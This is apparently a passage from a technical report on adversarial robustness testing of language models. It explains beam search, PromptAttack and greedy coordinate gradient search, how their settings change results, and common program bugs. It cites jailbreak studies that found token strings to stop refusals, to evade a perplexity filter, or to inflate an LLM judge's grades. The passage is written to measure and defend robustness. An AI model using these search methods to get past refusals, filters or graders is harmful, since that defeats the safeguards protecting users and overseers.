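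Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) found a score for this case in *LPDS*. They used templates for maths, finance and engineering problems. One template is a problem about how long someone will take to peel and cook a quantity of food, in which the name, the food and the numbers can vary. The template also contains the solution steps, which give the right answer for every version, so there is no need to check whether an edit has changed the answer.

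Their score measures how far a response strays from the responses the model gives when it solves other versions of the same problem correctly. They average the model's internal activations over the response at a layer about two thirds of the way through, which gives a list of numbers H. They do the same for 200 correct responses and calculate their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how those responses usually vary. The score is

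$$\mathrm{MD} = (H - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (H - \mu)$$

A response scores highly if it differs from the mean in ways that correct responses rarely do. For Llama-3.1-8B on the maths templates, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 80% of the time. With perplexity, which measures how improbable a response is under the model that produced it, the figure was only 44%, slightly worse than guessing. A search guided by the model's apparent uncertainty would therefore have had little useful information for finding wrong answers.

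The search is a beam search with one extra stage. Running the model on every candidate would cost too much, so the program first estimates each candidate's score from the embeddings of its words:

1. It changes one detail at a time in each version it has kept, and adds some random versions.
2. It gives every candidate the cheap score.
3. It picks 60% of the candidates for full scoring by that score and the other 40% at random, in case the cheap score is wrong.
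4. It runs the model on the chosen candidates and measures how far each response strays.
5. It keeps the 16 versions with the highest scores and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all.

Mondorf and colleagues compared the beam search with drawing the same number of versions at random from each template. Relative to the original problems, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell by 17.6% with the beam search and by 9.7% with random versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest drop under the beam search, at 2.3%. These are all open models from 2024.

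The drops in accuracy understate the worst case because they average over every version the search explored, up to 3,840 per template. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the 16 versions the search had kept was 0% for the median maths template. The model therefore got some versions of at least half the maths templates wrong, so its robust accuracy across all the maths templates is at most 50%. Thousands of random draws would probably have found at least one failure in many of the same templates. The averages show that beam search finds failures more efficiently than random draws, but not how many more templates it finds failures in.

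Some of the failures may come from harder arithmetic, since changing the numbers can make the calculations more difficult even though the logic stays the same. Mondorf and colleagues found that the errors on versions with middling scores were typically small arithmetic mistakes. To find out whether irrelevant details confuse the model, a tester could keep the numbers fixed and change only the names and objects.

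They also checked whether the score picks out useful failures by training Llama-3.1-8B on versions it had got wrong. Training on the lowest-scoring third raised its accuracy on the test set, which used different templates, from 69.3% to 72.9%, while training on the highest-scoring third raised it to 83.0%. They leave open whether the method would work as well without templates.

### Letting a language model propose the edits

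A customer can reword a message in ways that a thesaurus doesn't cover. PromptAttack, a method from Xu, Kong and colleagues' *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (2024), has a language model write the edits. The prompt gives the original sentence and its correct label, asks for a new sentence that has the same meaning but should get a different label, and describes one way to make the change.

There are nine such descriptions. Three cover changes to characters, such as adding a typo or putting up to two extra characters at the end. Three cover replacing words with synonyms, deleting unimportant words and adding neutral ones. The last three cover paraphrasing the sentence, changing its grammatical structure and adding a meaningless username after it.

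A filter then measures the share of words changed and automatically scores how similar the two sentences are. If the new sentence fails either check, the program uses the original instead. In the strongest version of the method, the program tries several kinds of edit and keeps one that changes the model's answer. In this report's terms, that is a single iteration with a small candidate set. The model gets no feedback on which of its edits came close to changing the answer, but the search needs only a few queries and no probabilities.

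On a set of film-review sentences, PromptAttack had a success rate of 75.23% against GPT-3.5, compared with 33.04% for ready-made examples from earlier work. The search method alone doesn't explain the difference, because earlier researchers had found their examples on other models, while PromptAttack generated new ones for GPT-3.5 and allowed different edits.

The edits also need checking. In one of the paper's examples, the model was supposed to replace words with synonyms but added the word "simply" instead. In another, a smiley added to the end of a scathing review changed the label from negative to positive. The review is still negative, but the smiley affects its tone, so some readers might not consider the change harmless.

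In this set-up, the model under test also writes the edits. A model that is bad at rewording sentences will produce weaker edits and can look more robust than it is. To compare several models, a tester should have the same model write the edits for all of them.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

A search limited to synonyms has only a handful of options per word. If the search can use any token, a ten-token string has about 500,000 possible single-token swaps for a model with a vocabulary of 50,257. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search uses the gradient to pick a few hundred of these swaps to score.

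The tester first chooses an output for the search to aim at. For the router, the search might look for ten tokens that make the model answer "sales" when they follow a message about an invoice. If x is the whole input and the chosen output consists of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The loss falls as the chosen output becomes more probable. If "sales" is a single token with a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. The search tries to lower this loss, whereas a search that accepts any wrong answer tries to raise the loss on the correct answer.

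To find out which tokens might lower it, the program needs a gradient, but tokens are discrete, with no values in between. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses GCG to find text that activates particular features inside a model, explains how to get one. The program writes each token as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this row by the embedding matrix E gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding, but it lets the program compute a gradient, which a lookup doesn't.

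Let X be the matrix of one-hot rows, e_i the embedding at position i, and E_v the embedding of token v. One backward pass through the model gives

$$G_{i,v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{i,v}} = E_v \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

for every position and every token in the vocabulary. If token u is now at position i, the estimated effect of replacing it with v is

$$\Delta L \approx (E_v - E_u) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L = G_{i,v} - G_{i,u}$$

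*CamoDocs* (2026), which applies this estimate to documents in a retrieval system, notes that the last term is the same for every replacement at a given position. The program can therefore rank the replacements by G_{i,v} alone, and the lowest values are the most promising. Without the estimate, it would have to run the model once for every token in the vocabulary.

The k best tokens at each position form the top-k pool. The program draws a random candidate set from the pools, runs the model on each candidate to find its true loss, and keeps the best. In pseudocode, with n editable tokens, T iterations and B candidates in each:

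```
target = "sales"
x = customer's message followed by n editable tokens
best = x

repeat T times:
    G = gradient of loss(x, target) for the one-hot tokens
    for each editable position i:
        pool[i] = the k tokens with the lowest G[i, v]

    candidates = empty list
    repeat B times:
        choose an editable position i at random
        choose a token v from pool[i] at random
        add a copy of x with token v at position i

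    compute loss(c, target) for every candidate c
    x = the candidate with the lowest loss
    if loss(x, target) < loss(best, target):
        best = x
    if the model's output for x is the target:
        return x

return best
```

The search changes only one token per iteration because each estimate assumes that all the other tokens stay the same. Two swaps that each look good alone may work badly together. The settings T, B and k can change the result considerably.

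The line that records the best string matters because the program moves to the best candidate even when every candidate is worse than the current string. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses GCG this way to find a text prompt that matches a given image. It runs 3,000 iterations and returns the best prompt from the whole run, which may not be the last.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

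The gradient describes how the loss changes when an embedding moves very slightly. Replacing a token moves the embedding to another token's position, and the loss can curve a great deal on the way.

Suppose each token's embedding is a single number e and the loss is (e − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. The model has two other tokens, at 1 and 3.

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
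|---|---|---|
| Token at 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Token at 3 | −6 | +3 |

The estimate ranks the token at 3 first, but swapping it in quadruples the loss, while swapping in the token at 1 reduces the loss to zero. A search that always uses the top-ranked token would therefore choose the wrong one. Putting both tokens in the pool and running the model on each avoids this mistake, but the check can't find the best token if that token isn't in the pool.

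According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), HotFlip evaluated only one candidate per iteration, while AutoPrompt and GCG evaluate several. *GlitchMiner*, a search for tokens that language models handle erratically, relies less on checking large batches because it considers only a small neighbourhood of tokens at a time, where the gradient estimate should be more accurate. *GlitchMiner* also treats gradients for one-hot tokens and for embeddings as separate methods, but they give the same ranking for swaps at a single position, as the equation for G_{i,v} shows.

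In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested several search methods on a task that always has a solution. They gave a small language model a random input of one to ten tokens, recorded its output, and used each method to try to recover the input.

GCG had a pool of 128 tokens per position and ran for up to 700 iterations with 700 candidates each, or roughly 490,700 forward passes. In the main test, the search had access to the probability of every possible next token. It recovered the exact input 11.8% of the time and put 29.1% of the tokens in the right place. In separate checks with that much information, the researchers' own method never identified a different input as the original, so GCG's misses, about 88% of cases, were almost certainly search failures rather than other inputs that fit equally well.

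A related method, ARCA, averages the gradient over several random tokens at a position, so the estimate depends less on the current token. It recovered 10.1% of inputs. The researchers' own method, SODA, searches with a weighted mixture of all the tokens at each position instead of swapping whole tokens. The program adjusts the weights gradually and reads off the token with the largest weight at each position. SODA recovered 79.5% of inputs.

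SODA's lead was much smaller when the methods had only 25 tokens of output text to work from, with 3.6% for SODA and 1.7% for GCG. Different inputs can produce the same text, so some of the inputs counted as misses may have worked just as well. The researchers gave GCG a similar amount of computing time, but they were comparing their own method with their reimplementations of others. Their printed pseudocode for GCG differs from the usual procedure. It accepts any swap that lowers the loss below its value at the start of the iteration and then builds on that swap, so it doesn't necessarily keep the best single swap. If their program works the same way, the 11.8% may not be a fair result for standard GCG.

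Recovering one particular input is also harder than finding any input that makes a model fail, so these percentages don't apply to robustness tests. They do show that a gradient-guided search can run the model hundreds of thousands of times and still miss a solution that exists.

### When the gradient step does not help

A gradient search isn't always better than one that doesn't use gradients, even when the weights are available. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) tested language models as graders of summaries and dialogue replies. They searched for a universal phrase, a short phrase that raises the grade of any text it follows.

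The main method was plain greedy search. The program tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average grade most on a small set of texts, and then searched for the next word the same way, up to four words. It never went back to change an earlier word. GCG then ran with its default settings, starting from the phrases that greedy search had found. It could change any token, so it had a chance to correct early choices.

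The measure of success was the average rank of the text with the phrase among the other texts for the same passage or dialogue. Each passage had 16 summaries and each dialogue had six replies. An average rank of 1 means the grader always put the altered text first. The table shows the results for overall quality with FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

| What the model graded | No phrase | Greedy phrase | After GCG |
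|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one at a time | 8.50 | 1.03 | 2.42 |
| Replies, one at a time | 3.50 | 1.07 | 3.56 |
| Summaries, in pairs | 8.50 | 7.96 | 7.88 |
| Replies, in pairs | 3.50 | 3.16 | 3.18 |

GCG made almost no difference when the model compared texts in pairs. It weakened the phrase's effect when the model graded texts one at a time, and eliminated that effect for dialogue replies. A tester who reported only the GCG result for dialogue replies would have concluded that the grader was robust, even though a four-word phrase almost always put a reply in first place.

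Raina and colleagues suggest this may be expected when a phrase is already well optimised. That explains why GCG had little to gain, but not why it made the phrases so much worse. One possible reason is that GCG moves to the best candidate in each round even if the current phrase is better. Another is that the loss GCG lowers may not match the average rank closely. GCG also started from finished phrases, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform from the same starting point.

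Adding a word in greedy search sometimes made the phrase less effective. When the model compared summaries in pairs, the two-word phrase gave an average rank of 9.75, worse than no phrase. The three-word phrase improved the rank to 6.97, but with a fourth word it worsened to 7.96. The program had to add a word in each round, and it chose the words using different passages from those used for these results.

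A tester can guard against both problems by saving the phrase from every round, including the starting phrase, and comparing them all on a separate set of texts to choose one. The final test should use texts that appeared in neither the search nor the comparison.

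## Iterations, candidate sets and other settings

Two testers can run greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search on the same model with the same allowed edits and report very different success rates because they chose different settings. The most basic settings are the number of iterations and the size of the candidate set. Multiplying them gives the number of edited inputs the model has to score.

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers run safety tests, puts a GCG run with default settings at 500 iterations of 512 candidates, or 256,000 evaluations per item. Its own experiments default to 250 iterations, or 128,000 evaluations. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares settings using 100 iterations of 512 candidates, or 51,200 evaluations. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning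 Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 iterations of 40 candidates on most of its text models, or 1,200 evaluations. All of these are GCG or variants of it, yet the largest budget is over 200 times the smallest, so "GCG with default settings" is too vague a description for comparing results.

### Iterations and candidates

Each iteration changes one token, so the number of iterations limits how far the search can get from its starting text. If each change falls at random on one of 20 positions, a run of 30 iterations leaves about four tokens unchanged, and a run of 500 changes each position about 25 times.

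A larger candidate set makes the search more likely to find a good swap in each iteration. With 20 editable positions and a top-k pool of 256 tokens for each, there are 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps. A set of 512 candidates covers at most 10% of them, and a set of 128 covers at most 2.5%. Actual coverage is slightly lower because the program draws swaps at random and can pick the same one twice.

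Low coverage does little harm while good swaps are common. If g of the M possible swaps would lower the loss, the chance that B random candidates include at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{M}\right)^{B}$$

| Candidates | Coverage of 5,120 swaps, at most | Chance of a good swap if 51 exist | Chance if 5 exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8% | 33% | 4% |
| 128 | 2.5% | 72% | 12% |
| 512 | 10% | 99% | 39% |
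| 1,024 | 20% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Going from 512 candidates to 1,024 hardly changes the chance of finding a helpful swap when 51 exist, but raises it noticeably when only five do. Helpful swaps tend to become rarer as the string improves, so a candidate set that is large enough at the start of a run may be too small later.

With a budget of 51,200 evaluations, a tester could run 100 iterations of 512 candidates or 400 iterations of 128. The second option gives the search four times as many chances to change a token. But when only five swaps would improve the string, a set of 128 misses all of them 88% of the time, compared with 61% for a set of 512. Standard GCG always moves to the best candidate in the set, so after a miss it moves to a string that is no better and probably worse. The better split depends on the model and on how far the search has got, so the tester needs to try both at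 the same total budget.

Large budgets also take a lot of time. Chen, Wei and colleagues report that 51,200 evaluations took an average of 662.6 seconds per item on an H800, a data-centre graphics processor. With 50 items and three random seeds, testing one version of the search takes about 28 hours. They therefore compared settings at 100 iterations and used up to 500 only for the final version.

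### Testing one change at a time

Chen, Wei and colleagues made these comparisons in a safety test, where they searched for a string of tokens that would stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from 2024, from refusing requests it should refuse. The model also had a filter that rejects improbable text. They counted a reply as a success if it contained none of ten stock refusal phrases, which is a loose standard.

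In the reference version, the program drew its swaps at random from the whole vocabulary, without using a gradient. For each request, it started from the string it had found for the previous one. The next four rows of the table each show that version with one change, and the last row shows the longer final run.

| Version | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 100 iterations | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
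| Gradient selects the pool | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
| Same starting text for every request | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| Tokens in the search and the final test can differ | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Search ignores the filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| Up to 500 iterations | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

If the testers had run only the version that ignores the filter, they could have reported that the system resisted 92% of searches. The reference version found failures for most of the same requests with the same number of evaluations.

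The gradient result is harder to interpret. Using the gradient to choose 256 tokens per position lowered the success rate by 48, 6 and 82 points across the three seeds. Chen, Wei and colleagues give a 95% interval of 36.7 to 53.3 points for the average drop, but they resampled only the requests, so the interval doesn't account for differences between seeds. An interval based on the three seeds would include zero. They also argue that gradients are unreliable when a defence includes non-differentiable steps, so the result may not apply to a model without a filter.

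*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence that the gradient is a weak guide. The concordance between the gradient's ranking of swaps and their true effects on the loss was only 0.044, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The paper compared swaps within the pool, so its result doesn't show whether the pool as a whole is better than a random selection of tokens. A tester can check this for a particular model by drawing half of the candidates from the pool and half from the whole vocabulary, then comparing how often each half supplies the best swap.

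### Length of the editable part

A longer string gives the search more ways to cause a failure, but also more to look through. Chen, Li and colleagues tested prefixes of three and five tokens on maths questions. They compared two models that write out their reasoning with five latent reasoning models, which instead work through a problem in a small number of internal vectors. All seven are small, with at most about two billion parameters.

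The table shows accuracy on 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The prefix figures are averages over three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Model | No prefix | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (written reasoning) | 40.67% | 30.22 ± 0.39% | 25.33 ± 5.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (written reasoning) | 77.33% | 60.67 ± 1.53% | 61.44 ± 3.42% |
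| CODI | 56.00% | 7.78 ± 0.77% | 3.89 ± 0.38% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67% | 1.00 ± 0.00% | 0.89 ± 0.19% |
| PCCoT | 48.33% | 2.67 ± 0.34% | 1.11 ± 0.51% |
| CoLaR | 27.33% | 0.67 ± 0.34% | 0.22 ± 0.19% |
| RoT | 24.33% | 8.00 ± 2.85% | 4.22 ± 0.96% |

Across this and two other sets of maths problems, the longer, five-token prefix gave lower accuracy in 17 of 21 comparisons. In the other four, including the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, it gave higher accuracy by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily come from variation between runs.

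Even a larger reversal wouldn't prove that the model resists longer prefixes better, because the search may have covered less of the larger space with the same budget. The sets of three-token and five-token prefixes also don't overlap. But a test that allows up to five tokens includes every three-token prefix, so any apparent improvement in robustness over the three-token test must come from the search.

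The variation between runs makes some of the other differences uncertain too. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 4.9 points lower with five tokens than with three, but the standard deviation for five tokens was 5.55 points. Three runs aren't enough to show that the longer prefix caused the drop.

The average also overstates the model's robust accuracy on these questions. Three results with a mean of 25.33% and a standard deviation of 5.55 points must include at least one no higher than about 22.1%, so the model's robust accuracy is at most that. Combining the failures from all three runs might lower it further.

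With so few evaluations, the higher figures in the table are the least certain. A longer search might greatly reduce the DeepSeek model's accuracy of 61.44%, whereas CoLaR's 0.22% can't fall much further. The results are good evidence that the latent models fail easily, but a larger budget might shrink the gap between them and the other two.

The choice of allowed tokens can matter as much as the number of tokens. CODI's accuracy was 7.78% when the search could use any token, but 26.00% when numbers were excluded. A tester might reasonably exclude numbers, since a reader could take a number in front of a maths question as part of the problem. Chen, Li and colleagues used another language model to check for this, and it classified very few of the prefixes as able to change the right answer.

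### Starting text, seeds and restarts

Chen, Wei and colleagues' success rate fell from 88% to 36% when the search started each request from the same text instead of from the previous request's string. The drop was 44, 56 and 56 points across the three seeds, so the evidence is much more consistent than it is for the gradient.

Because the program reuses strings, its starting string for the fiftieth request is the product of up to 49 earlier searches, or about 2.5 million evaluations. The failures are still real, because the test allows the same strings for every request. But the 88% doesn't measure how often a search of 51,200 evaluations succeeds when it starts from scratch, and the 36% is a better estimate of that.

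Reusing strings also means that the results for different requests aren't independent. A poor string found early can hinder later searches, which may be why the gradient version's success rate ranged from 4% to 82%. Testers who reuse strings should shuffle the items for each seed and report the order.

A restart is another attempt at the same item, from a different starting text or with different random draws. Testers who use repeated runs to measure how much the search varies should report the average and the spread. They can also treat the runs as restarts within one larger search and count an item as a failure if any run succeeds. The gradient version's average success rate was 42.7%, but it would have been at least 82% if its three runs had been restarts, because the second run alone reached 82%. The larger search would also have used three times the budget of a single run.

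The average success rate of one run doesn't show how much restarts would help. Suppose one run of a search causes the model to misroute 30% of a set of messages. If every message has a 30% chance of being misrouted in each run, three runs will find failures for 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of them. But if half of the messages have a 60% chance and the other half can't be misrouted, three runs will find failures for only 47%. To measure the benefit of restarts, the tester has to run them and record the results for each message.

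### When a lower loss is not a failure

The search optimizes the loss, so its progress can look better than it is. Suppose the router writes its answer as "Department: billing", and the search tries to make it write "Department: sales". The loss covers all three tokens of the target ("Department", the colon and "sales"). The router always writes the most probable next token. The probabilities here are invented.

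| Added string | "Department" | Colon | "sales" | "billing" | Loss | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 4.03 | billing |
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.94 | billing |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.36 | sales |

String A has the lowest loss, partly because it makes the word "Department" more probable, but the message still goes to billing. String B has a higher loss but sends the message to the wrong place. A program that returns only the lowest-loss string would return A and report no failure, even though it had already scored B.

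In this example, the tester could leave the first two tokens out of the loss. The tester could also subtract the probability of the right answer, "billing", from that of the wrong one, "sales", as Chen, Li and colleagues do. A positive score then means that "sales" is more probable than "billing". String A scores −0.15 and string B scores 0.10.

The problem is harder to avoid when a model writes longer replies. Many safety tests aim for an opening phrase that suggests the model is about to comply. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can produce the whole phrase and then give a safe answer. Some models may also be more likely than others to open with that phrase. When Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post, the loss for the same opening sentence varied widely. A model that rarely starts its replies that way can look robust because the phrase is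 harder for the search to produce.

For the router, this means using each model's normal answer format as the target. If one model writes "Sales" and another writes "Department: sales", using the same target for both would make the search harder on one of them, even if they route messages equally well.

### Stopping and choosing what to test

A search produces a new prompt in every iteration, and the tester has to decide which ones to test. Testing only the last prompt can miss a failure that appeared earlier and then disappeared, and testing only the one with the lowest loss can miss string B. Testing every prompt avoids both problems but gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

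Beyer and colleagues call testing one final prompt "single-trial" and testing many prompts "many-trial", and want researchers to keep the two separate. If a judge wrongly reports a failure for one harmless reply in 1,000, it has a 22% chance of making at least one such error over 250 independent harmless replies. Successive prompts often differ by only one token, so their replies aren't independent and the true figure may be lower, but the risk still grows with the number of prompts. The router test avoids this risk because its judge only compares department names.

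*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a software toolbox that tests the prompt from every iteration by default. This lets a tester calculate both figures from the same run and see when each failure first appeared. If the judge can be wrong, someone should read the replies it marks as failures.

The stopping rule affects the result when only the last prompt counts. Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute the rise from 88.0% to 99.3% in their final version to running 500 iterations instead of 100. But the longer runs also stopped as soon as a full reply counted as a success, while the shorter ones always ran all 100 iterations. A run that continues after a success can end on a string that no longer works, so some of the rise may come from the stopping rule. Their results don't separate the two effects.

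The stopping rule should also match the claim. A search that stops only when the router answers "sales" will continue past a string that sends an invoice message to technical support. If the phone company cares about messages reaching any wrong department, the search should stop at that string and record a failure.

### Reading a plateau

When further iterations stop producing failures, the model may have no failures left to find, or the search may be stuck. A graph of the success rate against the number of iterations levels off in both cases, so it can't show which one has happened.

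A plateau in accuracy can be misleading, because a different search may lower accuracy much further. Chen, Li and colleagues tested LVR, a model that answers questions about images, with a search that changed the images and had access only to the probabilities of the answers. It lowered accuracy from 70.66% to 57.33% after 50 queries, but 250 more queries lowered it only to 49.33%. A search that used the gradient lowered accuracy to 3.33% in 50 iterations.

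A tester who has reached a plateau can change one setting at a time and see whether the curve moves. These invented results show the number of messages, out of 100, for which a search has found a failure:

| Search | 50 iterations | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 candidates, one start | 21 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| 512 candidates, one start | 29 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| 512 candidates, four starts | 41 | 50 | 52 | 52 |

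All three searches stop finding new failures after 200 iterations. A tester who saw only the first row might conclude that 67 messages are safe. The larger candidate set shows that at least seven of those can fail, and the restarts find another 12. A different objective or search method might find failures that the last search missed.

Over 400 iterations, the first search in these rows scores 51,200 candidates per message, the second 204,800 and the third 819,200. That is fine for finding out whether the first search was stuck, but to find out which settings are most efficient, the tester should compare the searches after they have scored the same number of candidates. The second search reaches 51,200 candidates per message after 100 iterations, when it has found 37 failures, four more than the first search found with that number.

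Running the search on a problem small enough to solve completely is also useful. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and one editable position, the tester can try every token in about as many evaluations as 100 iterations of 512 candidates. If the search regularly misses damaging tokens here, its failure to find longer damaging strings is weak evidence that the model is robust. A search that passes this test can still get stuck with 20 editable positions, where the effect of each swap depends on the other tokens.

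### Faults in the program

A bug can change the success rate as much as a setting can, often without an error message. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several set-ups that a careful researcher might use. For each of 100 harmful requests, they counted a success if the prompt from any iteration worked.

One change involves the chat template, which adds markers around each message to show who is speaking. Another involves the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the conversation. The token filter removes strings that a user couldn't enter as text.

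| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Template recommended by the model's developer, strict token filter | 77% |
| Default template from a popular software library | 85% |
| Token filter from a common GCG program | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Weights rounded to eight bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Each rate has a standard error of about four points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large for that. Rounding the weights lowered the success rate by six points when the template stayed the same. Beyer and colleagues report a drop of 14 points, from 85% to 71%, but those two set-ups use different templates.

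Leaving a space token out of the target can cause a larger error. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, starts each reply with a token that represents a space. If the target omits that token, the search has to make the model drop it as well as produce the right words. In Beyer and colleagues' test, GCG's success rate after 250 iterations was 63% without the token and 91% with it. The mistake is hard to spot because converting tokens back into text often removes the space. Testers can catch it by comparing the tokens of a normal reply with those of the target.

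The edited input needs a similar check. The search works with tokens, but a customer sends text, which the system then splits into tokens again. If a message ends in "bill" and the search adds the token "ing" straight after it, the system may encode "billing" as a single token, so the model never receives the two tokens that the search tested.

Many programs check only the added string, so they miss token changes where it meets the rest of the prompt. *AdversariaLLM* recommends converting the whole conversation to text, tokenizing it again and comparing the result with the original tokens. In 3,000 GCG runs, this removed 56.4% of the strings, compared with 54.7% for an existing program that checked the string alone. The difference affected 94% of the runs.

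These errors can raise or lower the success rate. If the tester feeds the tokens directly to the model, the search may find failures that no customer could cause, which makes the model look less robust. If the search and the final test use different tokens, a string that worked in the search may not work in the test. This is probably why Chen, Wei and colleagues' success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3% when they stopped matching the tokens.

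A model can reply differently to the same prompt when the program processes it in a batch with others. Small rounding differences or mistakes in handling prompts of different lengths can change which token is most probable, and every later token may then change too. When a standard function generated Llama 3.1 8B's replies in batches, they matched the replies generated one at a time for an average of only 7.5 tokens. *AdversariaLLM*'s own function increased that to about 53. A one-word answer from the router has fewer chances to diverge, but an answer on the borderline between two departments could still change. The tester should rerun the failures one at a time, in the deployed model's numerical format.

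Some templates also insert the current date, so the same test can give the model a different prompt on another day. Saving the complete list of tokens for every prompt makes this easy to detect.

### Settings to report

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the search and see what limited it:

- The exact model version, the numerical format of its weights, the chat template and the system prompt, including any date.
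- The test items, how the tester chose them, and their order if the search reuses strings.
- The position and length of the editable part, and the tokens allowed in it.
- The objective, with the exact target tokens, and whether it covers the whole system or only the model.
- The number of iterations, the candidate-set size, the top-k pool and the total number of candidates scored per item.
- How the program chooses swaps, and whether it can move to a worse string.
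- The starting text, the number of restarts and the random seeds, with separate results for each seed.
- The stopping rule, and whether a success can come from the last prompt, the one with the lowest loss or any prompt in the run.
- The success rate at several points in the run, not only at the end.
- The check that each prompt keeps the same tokens after conversion to text and back.
- The software versions, the hardware and the batch size.

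## Counting queries, compute and repeated sampling

Even when every setting is reported, comparing two searches at ten steps each can be unfair, because the amount of computation per step can differ greatly. In each step, GCG with 128 candidates runs the target model 128 times to score edited inputs, computes a gradient and generates a response. In each step of a rewriting search, a second model rewrites the prompt and the target model answers it once. Over ten steps, GCG runs the target model well over a thousand times, while the rewriting search runs it ten times.

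### Units of effort

Testers can count effort in at least five ways:

| Unit | What it counts | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Prompts sent to the target system | Live systems that limit or monitor use | Work done on other models |
| Candidate evaluations | Edited inputs that the target model scores | Comparing settings of one search on one model | Gradients, rewriting models, length of the input |
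| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Arithmetic operations in all the models involved | Comparing different kinds of search | Memory limits and waiting time |
| Time | Hours on named hardware | Planning a test | Differences between processors and programs |
| Money | Bills for hardware or model access | Deciding what is affordable | Changes in prices |

Researchers define "query" differently. Yoo and colleagues count every scored candidate as a query. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts one query per step, however many candidates the search scores in that step. A ten-step GCG run with 128 candidates per step is therefore about 1,280 queries by the first definition and ten by the second.

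Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the processor, and gradients, rewriting models and judges can all be measured in the same unit. They acknowledge that FLOP counts leave out practical limits such as memory speed and how much of the work can run in parallel. In their experiments, a run over 200 requests on one graphics processor took 0.5 to 1 hour for the two searches that use less compute, and 3 to 10 hours for GCG.

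### What one step costs

When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, the number of operations is roughly

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL$$

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, that comes to 1.6 trillion operations, or 1.6 TFLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this formula to three searches in a safety test, where a failure means that the model complies with a harmful request. The template search puts the request into a ready-made template chosen at random. PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt after reading the target model's last response. The third search is GCG. In all three, a judge model reads every response. The costs per step are

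$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

where M is the target model, A the rewriting model and J the judge. The response has L_gen tokens, the judge reads L_J, the rewriting model processes L_A, and the prompt that GCG edits has L_opt. The 3 is the cost of the gradient, in forward passes, with an allowance for overhead.

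The next table gives the compute in TFLOPs for a target model and a judge with 8 billion parameters each. The lengths used are 100 tokens for the edited prompt, 250 for the response and 2,000 for the judge, which are in the middle of the ranges that Ehghaghi and colleagues report. The figure for the rewriting model is based on 7 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens.

| Part of the step | Template | PAIR | GCG |
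|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and gradient | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| Rewriting model | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 36 | 50 | 246 |

A GCG step uses about seven times as much compute as a template step. Without the judge, which accounts for nearly 90% of the template step's compute, the ratio would be over 50. The report should give the judge's share separately, because a tester needs the judge to measure success but someone who can recognise a failure at a glance does not.

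### From steps to a risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues use these costs to draw a risk-compute curve, which plots the success rate against the average compute per item. For n items and a limit of λ steps, the two coordinates are

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{items with a failure within } \lambda \text{ steps}}{n}, \qquad \text{average compute} = c \cdot \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n}{n}$$

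where c is the cost of one step, taken here as constant, and k_i is the number of steps that the search runs on item i. The search stops as soon as it succeeds on an item, and otherwise runs all λ steps.

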